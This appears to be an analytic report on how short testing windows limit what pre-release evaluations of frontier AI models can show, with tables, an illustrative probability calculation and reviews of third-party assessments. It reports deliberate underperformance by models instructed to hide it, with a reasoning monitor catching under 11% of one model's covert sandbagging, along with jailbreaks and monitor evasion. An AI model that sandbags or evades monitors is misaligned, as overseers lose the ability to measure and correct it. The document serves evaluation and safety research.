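| Domain | Case | Kind of test | Window | What the evaluator could conclude | What it said it could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | o1, UK AISI | Agentic | Not published | o1 solved most of the easier tasks and under half of the apprentice-level ones | How far o1's abilities went |
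| Hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI | Agentic, on a cyber range | Four days of testing | The model could reliably take over a hardened test network | How far its abilities went |
| AI research | o1-preview, METR | Agentic | 6 days | The model was no stronger than the best public model METR had tested | A confident upper bound |
| AI research | GPT-5, METR | Agentic, with a review of the model's reasoning | About three weeks | A time horizon of just over two hours, with deliberate underperformance unlikely | Extend the approach to stronger models without considerable work |
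| AI research | GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Agentic | Not published | The model fell short of the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement | A robust time horizon |
| Biology | o1, US AISI | Question sets | Not published | o1 matched experts on one of five sets | Whether o1 would help someone in a laboratory |
| Biology | GPT-5.5, SecureBio | Question sets, agentic tasks, conversations | 8 days | The model beat the experts' average on three question sets | Much about protein design, because the model refused so often |

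All of these evaluators could say what the model had done, but they were much less sure what else it could do or what the result meant outside the test.

In hacking and AI research, the evaluators weren't sure they had fully measured the models' abilities, and a few more days of repairs would probably have helped with o1 and o1-preview. In biology, the question sets gave clear scores, and the main doubt was whether evaluators could infer much about laboratory work from them.

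Longer testing windows didn't always lead to firmer conclusions. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days and reached one of the firmest conclusions in the table, because the model succeeded every time.

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows that the kind of test matters even when the evaluator is the same. AISI tested how well people could monitor the model by reading its reasoning. According to OpenAI, AISI finished four non-agentic tests but could not complete its agentic ones. It found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not establish whether the model does so in practice. AISI noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI doesn't explain why the agentic tests went unfinished, and AISI's safety pause that summer may have contributed as much as the short testing window.

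### Why a success settles more than a failure

Before GPT-6 Astra was released, two teams used it to look for serious flaws in real software. One team, Irregular, observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The other, a team of OpenAI's experts, had the model attack a widely used browser without hints and let it run up to 64 helper agents at once.

OpenAI reports that the model had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. A developer with only Irregular's results could reasonably have rated the model lower. The targets differed, so the comparison of effort is imperfect. Irregular also found serious flaws in other products.

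A high score can also mislead if the model saw the test material in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different one it recalled. To address this, OpenAI built a new test set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

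A model's failures are harder to check than its successes, because testers can always try something else. OpenAI describes its test results as a "lower bound" and says that better prompts, further training, longer runs and different scaffolds could reveal more capability.

Knowledge tests can also understate a model's abilities if it underperforms on purpose. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and both dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to hide that they were doing so, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but under 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch GPT-6 Astra underperforming covertly. Both models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that either hides its abilities unprompted.

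### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new models have some dangerous ability, so before testing, any one model has a 20% chance of having it. A test wrongly flags 5% of the harmless models. It catches 90% of the dangerous ones when done thoroughly and 50% when hurried.

| | Thorough test | Hurried test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 180 | 100 |
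| Dangerous models missed | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless models flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless models cleared | 760 | 760 |
| Chance of danger after a negative result | 20 / 780 = 2.6% | 100 / 860 = 11.6% |
| Chance of danger after a positive result | 180 / 220 = 82% | 100 / 140 = 71% |

In general, if p is the chance of danger before the test, c the share of dangerous models the test catches and f the share of harmless models it flags, the chance of danger after a negative result is:

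p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Hurrying the test weakens negative results more than positive ones. Danger is still likely after a positive result, at 71% compared with 82% for the thorough test. But after a negative result, the chance of danger is about four and a half times as high as with the thorough test, and still more than half the original 20%.

Nobody seems to have measured the catch rate of a real pre-release test, so 90% and 50% are only illustrative figures for careful and rushed testing. If short windows lower the catch rate of agentic tests more than that of question sets, negative results about hacking and AI research lose more of their value than negative results about biology.

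The calculation also uses a single number for the chance of catching a dangerous model, which doesn't suit biology. A question set may measure knowledge almost perfectly and still be a poor measure of whether the model would help someone grow a virus. Suppose nearly every strong model now outscores the experts, so the question set flags 99% of the dangerous models and 90% of the harmless ones. A positive result then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 21.6% (of every 1,000 models, 918 would be flagged, and 198 of those would be dangerous). A negative result would be very informative, but strong models now rarely produce one. A longer testing window would not change these figures.

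### What OpenAI's ratings of GPT-5.6 rested on

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and in hacking, and placed them below High in AI self-improvement. The evidence for Sol, the strongest of the three, was as follows:

| Domain | Rating | OpenAI's own tests | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
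| Biology and chemistry | High | Above the threshold on two of four tests of laboratory know-how; below it on all three design tests | SecureBio found record scores on several question sets and smaller gains on agentic tasks |
| Hacking | High | 96.7% on hard contest challenges; no complete attack on well-protected software | Irregular found it level with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger; AISI saw it complete The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts |
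| AI self-improvement | Below High | Gains over GPT-5.5, but many hard research bugs left unsolved | METR had no robust time horizon, and judged that the model would not fully automate AI research |

In biology, a High rating means that a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI had no proof that GPT-5.6 could do this, but it chose the rating as a precaution after the model family as a whole exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests of know-how, two of which may have become too easy. It added that laboratory trials might eventually change the conclusion. A quick positive result was enough here because it led to stronger safeguards and the models could still go on sale.

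The evidence that GPT-5.6 was below Critical in biology was weaker than it looked. By September, OpenAI was retiring two of the three design tests behind that finding. One was the protein-binding test on which GPT-5.5 had scored close to zero. Some checkpoints had inferred from the name of a setting that there was only one right answer. That flaw would have raised scores, so it doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low score of 7.6%. But the stronger GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, so the test probably wasn't tracking ability very well.

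OpenAI relied on long internal runs to rule out the Critical level in hacking. It had GPT-5.6 Sol search widely used, well-protected software for flaws in campaigns lasting several days. The model found promising flaws but never turned one into a complete attack, mainly because it was poor at judging which leads deserved more work. AISI had evidence on an easier question, and concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

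Outside evidence mattered least for AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated the model below its High threshold, but METR's conclusion was about the higher Critical threshold. The rating therefore depended on OpenAI's own tests, most of which it had introduced or revised for this release because the old ones were too easy or contained unsolvable problems.

Outside testing led to changes in the safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't report that any outside result changed a rating or delayed the release. Starting on 3 June, four private firms spent more than a month looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. That is longer than any disclosed window for testing a model's abilities since autumn 2024. OpenAI says it dealt with everything the firms found before launch.

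In every round of testing, AISI found jailbreaks that worked across many hacking requests, and it often found them within hours. OpenAI worked on fixes for those particular jailbreaks and went ahead with the release, although AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. A few hours of testing were enough to show that the safeguards could fail, but it would have taken much longer to show that they would hold.

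### How OpenAI arrived at the Critical rating

OpenAI began treating GPT-6 Astra as possibly Critical before it had proof that the model reached that level. It reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI paused internal work with the model where that work did not meet its new security rules, and said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

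By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model on 3 September.

This seems to be the clearest recent case of test results holding back a release. OpenAI attributes the first warning to its own tests and later listed Irregular's work among the expert assessments behind the rating. AISI's range results also support the rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but AISI published them in December, after both releases.

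An inconclusive test does less harm if the developer adds protections whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. But the developer first needs a reason to suspect one. OpenAI acted in August because GPT-6 Astra's scores were strikingly high. If a bad scaffold had kept them low, OpenAI might have had no reason to look further. OpenAI was also less cautious with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it placed below High despite lacking a robust outside measurement of the model's AI research ability.

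### Longer tests inside the company

Developers have their models for longer than any outsider does, so a short outside window may not matter much if the internal tests are good. The browser attack supports this, because it took 41 hours of running time, not counting the experts' checks, and OpenAI could repeat or extend it without asking anyone for access.

Extra testing time helps a developer less when its tests have become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's review of its own risks, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had stopped separating strong models from stronger ones. Anthropic still estimated the risk as "low", but with less confidence.

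METR, an outside reviewer, did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its claim of very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

METR had much deeper access when it returned to the subject in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had months with its models and still could not establish, to METR's satisfaction, whether they had crossed that threshold.

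Long internal tests are therefore good at finding dangerous abilities, as OpenAI's were with GPT-6 Astra. They do less to reassure the public that an ability is absent, because the company that wants to release the model also chooses the tests and judges the results.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

A developer can also switch on safeguards without waiting for proof that a model has a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did for biology. If testing misses such an ability, the safeguards will reduce the harm, provided they work.

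AISI's jailbreaks are one reason to doubt safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did better, and four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Safeguards can also fail because a developer overlooks a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap affected contractors rather than the public, but it lasted eleven months, far longer than any testing window.

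Safeguards seem somewhat weaker in hacking than in biology. On deliberately difficult examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the hacking ones. If that gap holds in real use, safeguards make up least for missed abilities in hacking, where short tests probably miss more of them.

A developer that treated every model as dangerous would also hold back a lot of useful work. To decide which flaws to fix first, defenders need sample attacks that prove a flaw is real. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write such attacks with its standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved security staff.

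Filters on users' requests also do little about automated AI research, because the people who would use a model to build its successor work for the developer.

### Staged releases and tests after launch

A developer can extend testing past the launch date by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers and planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue. If those testers had found something alarming, OpenAI could have withheld the functions from everyone else.

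A staged release works best when the developer already knows which ability to hold back. OpenAI restricted hacking functions because its tests had found them, and it would have had no reason to stage that part of the release if the tests had missed them. Early users may also be poor substitutes for evaluators, because they mostly want to get their own work done. A developer would need to give some of them the time, tools and permission to look for dangerous abilities.

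Outside testing continues after release. OpenAI kept outside assessments of GPT-5.6 going and set up a team to respond quickly to new jailbreaks. Tests after release, such as AISI's run of GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest cyber range, can take as long as needed.

Users have the model while testing continues after release. Someone who gets past the safeguards in the first week can find a software flaw and will still know about it whatever the developer does in the second month. Later tests also need continued access to a version that doesn't refuse testers' requests. Unless the developer makes a commitment before release, it can end that access or ignore the results.

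### Models with open weights

Most of these replies fail when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy the model, run it without the developer's filters and train it further to stop refusing harmful requests. Later tests can still warn the public, but the developer can't recall the copies.

The decision to publish therefore has to depend much more on the tests done beforehand. A developer might accept the illustrative calculation's 11.6% chance of a missed ability in a model that it runs on its own servers, behind filters it can tighten. The same chance is much harder to accept for a permanent release.

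Developers of open models could adopt part of the staged approach by first offering the model only through their own servers, letting outsiders test it for a few months, and then publishing the weights. Outsiders would also have to test the model as an attacker would, with its safeguards removed and after some further training. This would delay only the release of the weights.

### Models the company uses before release

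Testing before a public release also comes too late for risks from internal use, and some models never reach the public. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal system called Model 2 that it did not plan to release. A rule that requires outside testing only before a launch would not cover Model 2.

Companies have begun to add checks at an earlier point, before their own staff use a new model widely. OpenAI now requires new Astra models to pass alignment tests at this stage, and starts with a period of restricted use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process for the same stage, though both companies' checks are internal.

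METR has tried to assess companies instead of individual model releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent four weeks on a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls such periodic assessments "much more promising" for risks from misalignment than tests of one model at its public release. METR isn't a neutral judge of how well its own pilot went, but its argument about timing is sound.

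In October, Anthropic went further and announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and that it has no power to veto publication of METR's risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

### When the case for safety is that models can't do enough

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"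 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's checks. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

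METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied in part on the models' limited ability when it assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's own case in the August report also starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing. Anthropic lists among the limitations that these abilities might be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

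A company could argue that a model is safe because it is well aligned, because safeguards would stop it, or because it can't do enough damage. If outsiders don't find the evidence on alignment and safeguards strong enough, the company has to rely mostly on the third argument, which makes tests of ability more important. Short tests are worst at showing that a model can't do something, and the company has to show it again for each stronger model.

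The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited depends partly on its alignment, since a low test score is reassuring only if the model was really trying. A misaligned model might do badly on purpose, and GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from OpenAI's monitors when told to.

Better general methods could make release decisions less dependent on these tests, but they don't exist yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply trained their models to do well on the existing alignment tests.

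The chance that a new model has a dangerous ability is probably rising. If that chance rose from 20% to 50% in the illustrative calculation, the chance that a model with a negative result is dangerous would rise from 2.6% to 9.5% with the thorough test and from 11.6% to 34.5% with the hurried one. A test would have to catch 97.5% of dangerous models to bring the figure back to 2.6%.
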